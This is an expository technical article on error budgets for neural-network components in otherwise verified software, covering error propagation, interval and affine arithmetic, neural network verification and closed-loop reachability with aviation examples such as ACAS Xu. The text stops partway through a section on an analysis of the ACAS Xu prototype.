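# Error budgets for learned components in otherwise verified software systems

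## What an error budget is and how a learned component fits into one

An error budget is the total error that a system may tolerate, divided among its parts. Engineers draw one up when several imperfect parts contribute to a result that has to stay within limits. This is harder when one part is a learned component, meaning a model whose behaviour comes from training on data, plus the code that prepares its inputs and outputs. One example is a neural network that looks for signs in images from an aircraft's camera. The software around the network may well be verified, meaning a proof or certification process has shown that it meets a written specification. The network will still sometimes be wrong, and the verified software will act on the wrong answer exactly as its specification requires.

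### A budget for navigation

Aircraft navigation had a budget of this kind long before cockpits had neural networks. Planners need to know how far an aircraft may stray sideways from its route so they can keep a wide enough corridor clear. The *Performance-based Navigation (PBN) Manual* (2013) from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, attributes this deviation to three main sources. The path stored in the navigation computer can differ from the path the planners intended. The aircraft's estimate of its position can be wrong. The pilot or autopilot may also not steer exactly along the stored path.

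The limit applies to the total, and it appears in the name of each navigation standard. The 1 in RNP 1, for instance, means 1 nautical mile. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Performance-Based Navigation (PBN) and Area Navigation (RNAV)*, aircraft should stay within that distance for at least 95 percent of flight time.

ICAO treats path error as negligible because controls on the navigation database keep the stored path accurate, so the whole budget goes to position and steering errors. An engineer may assign a part no share of the budget when another process keeps its errors out.

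### Adding the parts together

Suppose the three errors in such a budget are 3, 4 and 12 metres. There are two usual ways to combine them:

- Worst-case sum: 3 + 4 + 12 = 19 metres.
- Root sum of squares: √(3² + 4² + 12²) = √169 = 13 metres.

The worst-case sum treats each figure as a hard limit and assumes that all three errors reach their limits at once, in the same direction. The total error therefore cannot exceed 19. The root sum of squares treats each figure as the typical spread, or standard deviation, of a random error. Independent errors often have opposite directions and partly cancel, so we add their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) instead of the standard deviations themselves.

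The lower figure therefore depends on assumptions, which ICAO states openly, that the navigation errors are independent, average out to zero, and follow a Gaussian distribution. Florida State University's teaching slides, *Error and Error Propagation*, call independence a great assumption for random error but "not so good for complex biases", and add that analysts must first remove any biases or show that they are small. If the three errors always rose and fell together, their standard deviations would add up to 19. A learned component could easily break these assumptions. If a network places the runway too far to the left whenever there is haze, its error does not average out over a hazy approach. The same haze may also degrade another sensor, in which case the two errors would not be independent.

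The 13-metre total is also not a hard limit, whereas the 19-metre total is one if each part has a hard limit. If the errors are Gaussian and each part stays within its own figure of 3, 4 or 12 metres 95 percent of the time, the total stays within 13 metres 95 percent of the time. It exceeds 19 metres about 0.4 percent of the time, because none of the parts has a hard limit.

The choice of method also affects which improvements are most useful. Halving the 3-metre error reduces the worst-case sum from 19 to 17.5 metres, but it reduces the root sum of squares only from 13 to about 12.7. Halving the 12-metre error reduces the root sum of squares to 7.8. The largest error dominates under that method, so if it comes from the learned component, improving the rest of the system reduces the total very little.

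Real budgets mix the two methods. For satellite navigation, ICAO accepts a shortcut in place of a detailed analysis. The receiver calculates how far off its position could be if it had an undetected fault. That figure must stay below a limit, which is found by doubling the required accuracy and subtracting the 95 percent steering error. With a required accuracy of 0.3 nautical miles and a steering error of 0.2, the limit is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 nautical miles. The subtraction makes no allowance for errors that cancel each other.

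### Size and frequency

So far, error has been measured in two ways, by its size, such as 13 metres, and by how often it is larger than the system can accept.

For the navigation budget, ICAO sets a 95 percent requirement and also requires an alert if the probability of straying more than twice the stated distance rises above 1 in 100,000. A Gaussian error that only just met the 95 percent requirement would still exceed twice the stated distance with a probability of about 9 in 100,000, nine times the limit. To satisfy both requirements, an aircraft with Gaussian errors has to keep its 95 percent error to roughly 0.89 of the stated distance.

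Engineers need to know how large errors can be when they set margins, such as how wide to make the corridor, how early to brake, and how much disturbance a controller can absorb. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, by Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, argues for setting such limits on the whole system. Engineers would require that the combined effect of all the imperfections never push the machine more than a given distance from its ideal path, rather than requiring each part to be perfect. Stability in the control engineer's sense does not guarantee this, because a car that always returns to its lane eventually can still swerve out of it on the way.

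Frequency is the natural unit when an output is simply right or wrong, such as when a detector either finds a sign or misses it. Regulators also need frequencies to decide whether a risk is acceptable, since the failure rate they allow depends on how much harm the failure would do. Engineers can convert an error measured in metres into a frequency by setting a threshold, such as 20 metres, and counting how often the error exceeds it.

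An error rate means little unless you state what it counts. If a camera sends ten pictures a second to a network that misreads one in a thousand, the error rate is 0.1 percent per picture, or 36 misread pictures an hour. How many of those matter depends on when they occur and how the rest of the system handles a single bad picture. Xu and colleagues make the same point about control programs that finish a calculation too late. A late result may be harmless while the machine is holding a steady course but dangerous during a sharp manoeuvre, and a simple count doesn't distinguish between the two.

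### Why ordinary software has no failure probability

"Verified" has a narrower meaning in engineering than in everyday speech. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) distinguishes verification, which checks whether engineers built the system correctly, from validation, which checks whether they built the right system. Verified software matches its specification, including any mistakes in it.

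DO-178C sets out this work for aircraft software, and the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists its contents. Developers review the requirements, architecture and source code. They write tests from the requirements, covering normal and abnormal inputs, and analyse how much of the code those tests exercised. They also keep records linking requirements to code and test results. A supplement covers formal methods, which can replace some of this work with mathematical proof.

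None of this produces a number such as "one failure in a million hours". Engineers do calculate such numbers for hardware. A working relay can burn out, and engineers can estimate how often that happens from the records of thousands of similar relays. Software does not wear out. If a program contains a mistake, every copy has contained it since the first day, and it will cause an error whenever the program receives inputs that trigger it.

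Aviation rules reflect this difference. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a failure as an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended, and an error as a mistake, for instance in requirements, design or implementation. Errors can cause failures but do not count as failures. The version it replaced, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), explains that software is kept out of the probability calculations because it is not feasible to assess how many errors remain after development and testing, or of what kind. The FAA regards exhaustive testing of complex systems as impossible or impractical, but developers can instead follow a disciplined process for finding and correcting mistakes, known as development assurance.

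Safety engineers make the same distinction when they calculate risk. Their standard tool is the fault tree, a diagram that traces a dangerous event back to the combinations of causes that could produce it and attaches a probability to each. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that recommended practice leaves mistakes in conventional software out of the tree. Software gets no share of the budget because, much as with the stored path in navigation, a process is supposed to keep its errors out. The fault tree does not record how confident engineers are that the process has succeeded.

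The assurance level, a grade set by the severity of a failure's effects, determines how strict the development process must be. Aviation uses levels A to E, with A the strictest, and the car industry uses ASIL A to D, with D the strictest. DO-178C has 71 objectives for level A software and 26 for level D. No formula converts these grades into failure rates. Pai describes assurance levels and numerical safety targets as addressing different concerns, linked by severity. A worse possible outcome requires both a stricter level for development and a lower probability of failure.

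### Where a trained network fits

A trained network resembles both hardware and software in some ways, but the usual methods for treating them don't quite suit it. Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, gives the example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a restricted area. A camera films the view ahead, a network searches the pictures for "No Entry" signs, and further code checks whether enough of twelve consecutive pictures contain a sign to justify a warning.

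Once training ends and the network no longer changes, it is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. If it misses the sign in a picture today, it will miss the sign in an identical picture next year. Its errors are therefore systematic, as software errors are, and don't come from wear or chance.

The remedy for mistakes in software is to find and remove them, but nobody can list a neural network's mistakes. This is first of all because the network is hard to specify. The National Academies point out that it is unclear how to specify formally that an image contains a car. In practice, the training and test data serve as the specification, which is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible combination of inputs. Verification then has to rely on testing. In the same study, the National Academies conclude that perception systems built with machine learning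 "will never be perfect" and that designers must plan for this.

What engineers can do is describe how often the troublesome inputs occur. Pai defines the failure probability of a network as a sum over all possible inputs:

probability of failure = Σ 1(x) × Pr(x)

Here Pr(x) is the probability that input x occurs in use, and 1(x) equals 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. The network determines 1(x), which is fixed, so all the randomness comes from which inputs the environment supplies, as described by Pr(x).

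The error rate of a learned component depends on both the component and its surroundings. For example, a network might miss every sign with a low sun behind it and make no other mistakes. At an airport where 1 percent of the pictures containing a sign look like that, its failure probability would be 1 percent. At another airport, where the taxiways face the sunset and the share is 5 percent, the same network would have a failure probability of 5 percent. The National Academies describe a similar case in which a system for reading medical images is trained on patients at a university hospital and then makes more errors at a hospital with a very different mix of patients.

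Ordinary software also fits this formula, since a program with a bug fails on certain inputs and those inputs turn up with some frequency. The difference is mostly in what engineers expect to remain when they finish. When they find a bug in a conventional program, they can usually trace it to particular lines and correct them, and they aim to finish with no bugs. They expect a network to keep making errors after training, often enough for a test to measure, and more training may remove some errors while introducing others. A failure probability is therefore a reasonable way to describe a network, provided the test inputs resemble the ones it will receive in service.

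Pai therefore includes the sign detector in the fault tree and assigns it a probability, as if it were hardware, and acknowledges that this departs from convention. He expects regulators to require a numerical target for learned components in addition to an assurance level. The code still has to be free of programming mistakes, and the trained behaviour also has to be right often enough.

The number matters more because of how a network fails. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* treats malfunction and unintended function as failures that are often more serious than loss of function. A camera that goes dark is easy to notice, but a network that misses a sign produces an ordinary-looking output meaning "no sign here", which gives the downstream software no indication of an error.

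### Four answers and three disputes

Engineers have four main ways of dealing with a learned component. They can prove a worst-case bound, which limits the size of the error for every input in a stated set. They can budget a failure rate and gather evidence that the component stays below it. They can check or contain the component at run time, for example with a monitor that hands control to a simpler, verified program when it detects a problem. Or they can restrict the component to an operational domain, a written set of conditions in which it is meant to work. A single system may use all four, but their advocates disagree about how far to rely on each. The disagreement comes down to three questions: whether an error bound for perception still holds outside the data used to test it, whether anyone can demonstrate a very low failure rate or achieve one by combining redundant parts that fail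 more often, and whether monitors and fallbacks still work when their own inputs are wrong.

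## Worst-case bounds: carrying an error through the surrounding software

Aircraft software already tolerates small errors in its arithmetic. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of digits, so most additions and multiplications involve some rounding. *Exploiting Binary Floating-Point Representations for Constraint Propagation* (2013) describes this arithmetic as the norm in modern avionics. Engineers accept the rounding because each error has a hard limit. *Bean* (Kellison, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) puts that limit at 2⁻⁵³ for the common 64-bit format, or about one part in 9 quadrillion, provided the result is neither too large nor too small for the format.

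Numerical analysts study how such errors build up, and their methods don't depend on where an error came from. Higham (2020), in *What is Numerical Stability?*, assumes rounding errors but adds that in principle they can come from any source. If someone proves that a network measuring distance is never wrong by more than a metre, engineers can calculate a limit on the resulting error in the rest of the software, even though the network learned from data and even if nobody can explain its mistakes. That limit holds even if every error peaks at once. Proving the network's own limit is a separate and harder problem, and some methods show only that it holds with a stated probability.

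### Forward and backward error

Suppose the correct output of a calculation is y = f(x), but the system produces ŷ instead. The forward error is the error in the output. The backward error is the smallest change to the input that would make ŷ the correct answer. As fractions, they are:

forward error = |ŷ − y| / |y|

backward error = the smallest |Δx| / |x| for which ŷ = f(x + Δx)

*What Is Backward Error?* (Higham, 2020) recounts how James Wilkinson developed backward error analysis for rounding errors in the 1950s and 1960s. The method also suits a learned component that feeds verified software. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and a network estimates its speed as 22. Verified code then calculates the stopping distance as v²/(2a), with a braking deceleration a of 5 metres per second squared. The correct answer is 40 metres, but the code returns 48.4, which is exactly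 right for a car travelling at 22. The backward error, measured in the speed, is 10 percent, and the forward error, measured in the stopping distance, is 21 percent.

A teaching handout from UC Davis divides the total error into a part from inexact data and a part from the algorithm. The data part depends only on the problem. In the braking example it accounts for nearly all of the 8.4 metres, so better programming would not help. Engineers would have to improve the network or change what the software calculates from its output.

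### How much a calculation amplifies an error

The condition number measures how sensitive an answer is to small relative changes in the input. For a function of one variable, Higham (2020), in *What Is a Condition Number?*, gives it as:

condition number = |x f′(x) / f(x)|

Here f′ is the derivative, or slope, of f. For small errors, the forward error is at most roughly the condition number times the backward error. The stopping distance has a condition number of 2, so a 10 percent error in speed should produce an error of about 20 percent in the stopping distance. The actual error is 21 percent.

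When there are several inputs, engineers can use the first-order rule:

|Δy| ≤ |∂f/∂x₁| × |Δx₁| + |∂f/∂x₂| × |Δx₂| + …

Each derivative is how many units the output moves when that input moves by one unit. The rule is the worst-case sum from the navigation budget, with each error weighted by its effect on the output.

Small input errors can have large effects when a program subtracts two similar numbers. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second is behind another travelling at 29, and the software subtracts the speeds to find how fast the gap is closing. If each speed has an error of up to 1 percent, the errors can reach 0.30 and 0.29 metres per second. The difference has a derivative of size 1 with respect to each speed, so in the worst case the errors add up to 0.59, which is 59 percent of the true closing speed of 1. With a gap of 20 metres, the estimated time to collision could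 range from about 13 to 49 seconds instead of 20. A sensor that measured the closing speed directly to within 1 percent would be wrong by at most 0.01 metres per second.

The first-order rule is exact for subtraction but approximate for curved functions, because it uses the slope at a single point. If the network in the braking example were wrong by 10 metres per second instead of 2, the rule would give an error of 40 metres, but the true error could be 50. For y = x² at x = 0, where the slope is zero, the rule gives an output error of zero however large the input error is. The rule also fails at a corner or a jump, where there is no derivative.

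For large errors, engineers can keep the terms that the rule leaves out. *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (2026) does this for each layer of a network, by tracking a limit B on the size of each quantity and a limit E on its error. Leaving rounding aside, the error in a product of A and B is at most:

B_A × E_B + E_A × B_B + E_A × E_B

The first-order rule omits the last term. That hardly matters if both factors have errors of 1 percent, but if both have errors of 40 percent, the rule gives a worst-case error of 80 percent in the product when the actual worst case is 96 percent.

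Engineers can also use the steepest slope anywhere in a stated range. A function has Lipschitz constant K over that range if, for every pair of inputs in it:

|f(x) − f(x̂)| ≤ K × |x − x̂|

For speeds up to 30 metres per second, the slope of the stopping distance never exceeds 6. A 2-metre-per-second error therefore changes the computed distance by at most 12 metres if the true and estimated speeds are both in that range. This bound is looser than the actual 8.4 metres, but it is guaranteed. The range must be limited because the slope keeps rising with speed, so no single constant covers all speeds.

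### Chains of components

Lipschitz constants multiply when one component feeds another. Suppose three components add errors of at most E₁, E₂ and E₃, and the second and third have Lipschitz constants L₂ and L₃. Then:

total error ≤ L₃ × L₂ × E₁ + L₃ × E₂ + E₃

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exactness at Inference* that errors compound when fitted models are chained. The formula puts an upper bound on the total error. If all three errors are 0.1 and both constants are 3, the total is at most 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.3. A perception network usually comes first, so every later component can amplify its error. To keep the total below 1 with the other two errors unchanged, the network's error must be below (1 − 0.4)/9, or about 0.067.

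Backward errors are harder to combine. Kellison and colleagues warn that two programs with small backward errors may not have a small one when joined. Suppose both programs use the same speed, and one gives the exact answer for 19.9 while the other does so for 20.1. There may be no single speed for which the combined output is correct. Their programming language, Bean, which derives limits on backward error automatically, avoids this by not allowing two parts of a program to assign backward error to the same variable.

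### From the network to the system and back

In a closed loop, today's error affects tomorrow's input, so a limit for one step is not enough. Let x be an aircraft's distance in metres from the centreline of a taxiway, with positive values on one side and negative values on the other. At each step the distance changes to x′:

x′ = 1.1x + u + d, where u = −0.5(x + e)

Without steering, the deviation would grow by 10 percent per step. The steering correction u removes half of the deviation that the network reports, and e is the network's error. Wind and bumps add a disturbance d of at most 0.3 metres. Substituting for u gives:

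x′ = 0.6x − 0.5e + d

If the network's error never exceeds E, each step keeps 60 percent of the old deviation and adds at most 0.5E + 0.3. These additions form a shrinking series, 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 and so on, which sums to 1/0.4. The long-run limit is therefore:

|x| ≤ (0.5E + 0.3) / 0.4

Engineers can use a bound on the network's error to calculate a bound on the system's error. If the network's error is at most 0.5 metres, the aircraft's deviation has a limit of 1.375 metres, and if it is at most 1 metre, the limit is 2 metres. Engineers can also work backwards from the system's requirement to find how much network error is acceptable. If the aircraft must stay within 2 metres of the centreline, then 0.5E + 0.3 can be at most 0.8, so E can be at most 1 metre. The network's error then accounts for up to 1.25 metres of the deviation and the disturbance for the other 0.75. An aircraft that starts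 within 2 metres of the centreline stays within 2 metres, while one that starts 5 metres out gradually returns towards that limit.

The deviation can approach the 2-metre limit if haze makes the network wrong by a metre in the same direction at every step and a steady crosswind pushes the aircraft the same way.

The allowance also depends on the controller. With the same 2-metre requirement, different steering corrections give:

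| Share of reported deviation corrected per step | Error allowed to the network |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 metres |
| 0.5 | 1 metre |
| 1 | 1.5 metres |
| 1.5 | 0.6 metres |

The disturbance alone uses up the 2-metre error budget if the controller steers weakly. Steering very strongly makes the aircraft overshoot and amplifies the network's errors. Adjusting the controller may therefore be easier than training a better network.

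All of this holds only if the multiplier on x, here 0.6, is less than 1 in absolute value. Otherwise errors can accumulate without limit. *Exploiting Binary Floating-Point Representations for Constraint Propagation* describes a failure in which tiny rounding errors at each step of a long loop added up to a serious inaccuracy.

If the network's error is a percentage of x, it changes the multiplier itself. An error of up to 20 percent of the true deviation can raise the multiplier from 0.6 to 0.7. At 80 percent, the multiplier can reach 1, and there is no long-run limit. In Xu and colleagues' calculations for a five-variable system, large relative errors in the networks' estimates made some trajectories diverge.

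The same calculation works for systems with many variables if matrices replace 1.1 and 0.5. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) similarly bounds the extra deviation from a target path by a fixed gain times the perception error. In the taxiway example, that gain is 1.25.

If several networks share an allowance, engineers have to decide which should be the most accurate. Xu and colleagues tested this on a simulated racing car with separate networks for track width, sideways position and orientation. They estimated how strongly an error in each would affect the closed loop, and scored width and position at 5.62 each and orientation at 5.28. Using the larger networks for width and position produced the smallest deviations from the ideal path. One large network for width did better than two large ones for position and orientation, with fewer resources. The scores don't fully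 explain that result, because width and position tied and Xu and colleagues use the scores only to rank the variables.

### Interval and affine arithmetic

Interval arithmetic can carry an error through a long program automatically. It replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it. For example, if x lies in [2, 4] and y in [−3, 2], then x + y lies in [−1, 6].

Interval arithmetic always returns a range that contains the true one, but it is often far too wide because the method doesn't track which quantities are related. *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic* (Stolfi and de Figueiredo, 2003) gives the extreme case of x − x. With x in [2, 5], interval arithmetic returns [−3, 3], although the answer is always zero. For x(10 − x) with x in [3, 5], it returns [15, 35], which is five times as wide as the true range of [21, 25]. Narrowing the input to [3.9, 4.1] still gives a range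 five times too wide, so a more accurate sensor doesn't remove the overestimate.

Over many steps these factors tend to multiply, and the taxiway loop shows how large the overestimate can get. In its original form, x appears once in the motion and again in the steering correction. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as unrelated, as if the controller might steer the wrong way, so it adds 0.5 to 1.1 instead of subtracting it, which gives a multiplier of 1.6. If the aircraft starts on the centreline and the network error is at most 1 metre, the calculated range after ten steps is about ±145 metres, while the true range is just under ±2 metres.

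Affine arithmetic keeps track of the relationships. It writes each quantity as a central value plus separate contributions from each source of uncertainty:

x = x₀ + x₁ε₁ + x₂ε₂ + …

Each ε is an unknown number between −1 and 1, and the same ε can appear in several quantities. In x − x, the contributions cancel exactly. In the taxiway loop, 1.1 and −0.5 add to 0.6, and the calculation recovers the correct limit. The final expression also shows how much of the uncertainty comes from the network and how much from the disturbance, and this breakdown is an error budget.

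Shared errors can also make a result more accurate than a simple worst case suggests. If one miscalibration makes both car speeds 1 percent too high, a true difference of 1 between them becomes 1.01, an error of only 0.01. Engineers would need evidence that both speeds have the same percentage error before using this smaller figure.

Affine arithmetic is exact, apart from rounding, for addition, subtraction and multiplication by constants. For other operations it uses a linear approximation and adds a new ε term to cover the error. De Figueiredo and Stolfi (2002) compare the methods in *Affine Arithmetic* on (10 + x)(10 − x) with x in [−2, 2]. The true range is 4 units wide, affine arithmetic gives 8, and interval arithmetic gives 80. Affine arithmetic takes more computation than interval arithmetic because the list of ε terms grows. Xu and colleagues control this growth by repeatedly replacing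 the set of possible states with a simpler shape that encloses it, which adds some width.

### When a small error changes a decision

So far, a smaller error in the network's output has meant a smaller bound on the error in the result, but this can fail when the surrounding code contains an if-statement. Suppose verified code applies full braking whenever the gap to the car ahead is under 30 metres, and otherwise doesn't brake. If the true gap is 30.01 metres and the network's estimate is 2 centimetres too low, the code brakes fully when it shouldn't brake at all. No Lipschitz constant can bound this jump, because an even smaller error can cause the same jump when the true gap is closer to 30 metres.

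Proving the code correct does not rule this out. Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012), in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, point out that a program can give the correct output for every input and still change its output radically when the input contains a little noise. But they also show that branches are often harmless, as in the upper of these two programs:

- If x > 2, return x/2; otherwise return −5x + 11.
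- If x > 0, return x + 1; otherwise return x.

Both branches of the upper program give 1 at x = 2, so its output does not jump. Its Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope, 5. The lower program's output jumps from 0 to 1 as x passes zero.

A sorting program makes many comparisons, yet if every number in a list changes by at most 1, every entry in the sorted list also changes by at most 1. In a route planner, small changes in road lengths cause only a limited change in the length of the shortest route, but they can change the route itself completely. This affects a component that steers along the route, but not one that reads only its length.

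Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that an if-statement causes no jump by showing that each branch is continuous and that the branches agree wherever a tiny change could flip the condition. Their mostly automatic tool proved continuity for 11 of 13 standard algorithms and found the best possible Lipschitz constant for nine of them. For one shortest-path algorithm, the constant it found grew exponentially with the cube of the input size, making the bound valid but useless in practice. They acknowledge that complete software systems are rarely continuous, so the method is mainly useful for individual modules.

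Where a jump remains, engineers can try to bound its size. *Robustness analysis of finite precision implementations* (2013) does this for rounding errors by finding the inputs that could lead to the wrong branch and bounding the difference between the two results. Engineers can then include the bounded jump in the budget as a disturbance. If the wrong branch could move the taxiing aircraft by an extra 0.2 metres per step, the network's allowance would fall from 1 metre to 0.6 metres.

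Engineers can also make the program report that a decision is uncertain. *Eliminating Unstable Tests in Floating-Point Programs* (Titolo, Muñoz and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to rewrite code automatically so that it returns a warning whenever rounding might have changed which branch the program takes. They applied this to NASA code that checks whether a drone is inside a permitted area. *Automatic generation and verification of test-stable floating-point code* (2020) describes how the rewrite replaces one condition with two stricter ones. For a network with an error of up to 1 metre, the braking code would brake if the measured gap were below 29 metres, continue if it were at least 31, and return a warning in between.

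Rounding errors are so small that such warnings should be rare. With a learned component, the uncertain band is 2 metres wide, and a car following at about 30 metres could spend a long time inside it. The software could brake throughout the band, which would cause some unnecessary braking. But a car that must pass an obstacle on either the left or the right may have no such cautious default.

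## Proving a worst-case bound for the network and its control loop

The taxiway calculation assumed that the network's error never exceeds E. Testing cannot establish this, because each test covers one input and even a narrow range contains far too many inputs to try. Engineers instead use a network verifier, a program that analyses a whole region of inputs at once. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues) defines the verifier's task: given a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, show that the network's output f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. If Y contains only outputs within a metre of the correct answer, a proof gives E = 1 metre for that region.

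### Bounding a small network by hand

Many networks consist of weighted sums and a simple function called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Here is a network with two ReLUs, for x between −1 and 1:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

When x is negative, the second ReLU gives zero and f(x) = x + 1, which rises from 0 to 1. When x is positive, f(x) = x + 1 − x = 1. The true range is therefore [0, 1].

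Propagating intervals through the network one operation at a time bounds the output with the least computation. Since x + 1 lies in [0, 2], so does ReLU(x + 1), and ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]. Subtracting gives [−1, 2], which is three times as wide as the true range because, as with x − x, the method ignores that both terms depend on the same x.

Linear relaxation keeps that connection by trapping each ReLU between two straight lines. Here x + 1 is never negative, so ReLU(x + 1) is simply x + 1. ReLU(x) bends at zero. It lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and above any line ax with a between 0 and 1. Substituting these lines gives:

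(x + 1)/2 ≤ f(x) ≤ 1 + (1 − a)x

The left side is never below 0, and the right side is never above 2 − a. Choosing a = 0 gives the range [0, 2]. Affine arithmetic, which uses parallel lines, sets a = 0.5 and gives [0, 1.5]. Choosing a = 1 gives the exact range, [0, 1]. Because the slopes affect how tight the range is, good verifiers search for the best ones.

A verifier can also split the region into cases. Splitting at zero makes ReLU(x) linear on each half. The output is then x + 1 on the left and 1 on the right, so the combined bound is [0, 1] regardless of the slope the verifier would have chosen without the split. Splitting at zero would not be enough with plain intervals, which still give [0, 2] on the right half.

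With more bends, choosing good slopes is often not enough to give a tight bound. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) has a true range of [0, 0.5] on the same inputs, but the best lines give the wider range [−0.25, 0.75]. After one split at zero, the lines give the exact range.

Splitting at every one of 300 ReLUs could produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, too many to check, so verifiers use branch and bound. They bound the network's output over the whole region, stop if that settles whether the property holds, and otherwise split the region and try again on each part. They also search for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. The problem is NP-complete (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*), so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. A verifier may return a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time with neither.

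### What current verifiers can prove

Researchers compare verifiers every year in the VNN-COMP competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 questions in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 questions, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.

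| Networks | Parameters | Average time limit per question | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 2 minutes | 186 of 186 |
| Database and video-streaming components | 33,000 to 37 million | 2 minutes | 194 of 194 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | half a minute | 80 of 80 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
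| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG16 questions allow only one pixel to change, while others allow slight changes to all 150,528 values in the image. α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of 60 questions on another set of image classifiers, even though engineers had trained those networks to make robustness proofs possible.

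An image question typically covers a small neighbourhood of one picture, so 18 proofs about VGG16 cover only 18 such neighbourhoods. The database questions come closer to an error budget. One kind of network predicts where a record is stored, and the verifier proves a limit on its prediction error over a stated range of inputs.

Verifiers are also software and can be wrong. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers scored as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. It is easy to check a counterexample by running the network on it, but not to check a claim that none exists. The organisers' long-term goal is to require tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

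### Properties of the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a large table. For an early prototype, researchers compressed the table by a factor of 1,000 using 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs. The system chooses a network based on its previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. The network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

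Researchers wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires a turn if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Another requires that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" never has the highest score, which would make it the least preferred option. Early checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 questions within the two-minute limits, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

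*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that the property about distant, slower aircraft fails on 34 of the 45 networks, and estimates how much of the input region violates it. For one network, the share is at least 2.35 percent. This figure weights every point in the region equally, regardless of how often aircraft actually meet that way, so it is not a failure rate in flight.

Even if every network passed every check, the aircraft could still collide. Each check covers a single decision, so a network can pass even if a turn comes too late or the system cancels it a second later. To rule out collisions, engineers have to analyze the decisions over time together with the aircraft's motion.

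### Following the control loop

Closed-loop reachability analysis does this by repeating the same steps:

1. Start with a set of states the system could be in, such as a range of positions and speeds.
2. Bound the inputs the network could receive from those states.
3. Bound the network's possible outputs.
4. Use the equations of motion to bound the states that could follow.
5. Repeat from the new set.

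If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) explains that computing the exact sets is usually intractable, so tools compute larger sets that are certain to contain them. If a larger set contains an unsafe state, the system may be able to reach that state, or the overestimate may have added it.

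As in the taxiway loop, the overestimate can grow at every step. Suppose the first example network controls a vehicle that drifts sideways by 0.5 metres per step, so its deviation becomes x′ = x − f(x) + 0.5. If x starts in [−1, 1], it lies in [−0.5, 0.5] after one step and [−0.5, 0] after two, then settles at −0.5. A tool that uses only the bound 0 ≤ f(x) ≤ 1 would calculate [−1.5, 1.5], then [−2, 2], and the intervals would keep widening without limit. Linear relaxation can avoid this because it keeps f(x) as a function of x, and with the right slopes it gives exactly [−0.5, 0.5] after the first step.

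ARCH-COMP, the competition that Sasaki and colleagues report on, tests tools on control loops. In 2026 four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, whose controllers had at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. All four proved, each in 3.2 seconds or less, that a car with adaptive cruise control keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead slows down.

A quadrotor with 12 state variables was harder. One tool proved the property in 33 seconds, but another needed nearly an hour and had to divide the starting region into 1,024 parts. A third succeeded only after shrinking the starting region to a hundredth of its width in each of six dimensions. No tool settled the spacecraft docking benchmark. Simulations looked stable, but the set that CORA calculated grew rapidly, much as in the vehicle example.

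Training a controller on whole sets of inputs can make the proof easier. For a robot that had to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 2.3 seconds to verify a controller trained this way and 412 seconds to verify one with ordinary training.

The result also depends on how engineers model everything outside the network. One benchmark uses VerticalCAS, a related system that tells pilots to climb or descend. The tools tested four initial climb rates over ten one-second steps. When the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, the tools proved two cases safe and found dangerous encounters in the other two. When the pilot always chose the worst permitted acceleration, only one case was safe, even though the networks were the same.

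### The unsafe prototype

Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the 45 networks in closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors were perfect, that the aircraft followed each advisory immediately and exactly, and that the other aircraft flew straight at constant speed.

They modified the system to round positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running a network. Each network could then receive only a finite number of different inputs, so they could run it on the relevant ones instead of bounding it. This works when there are few inputs, regardless of the network's size or design.

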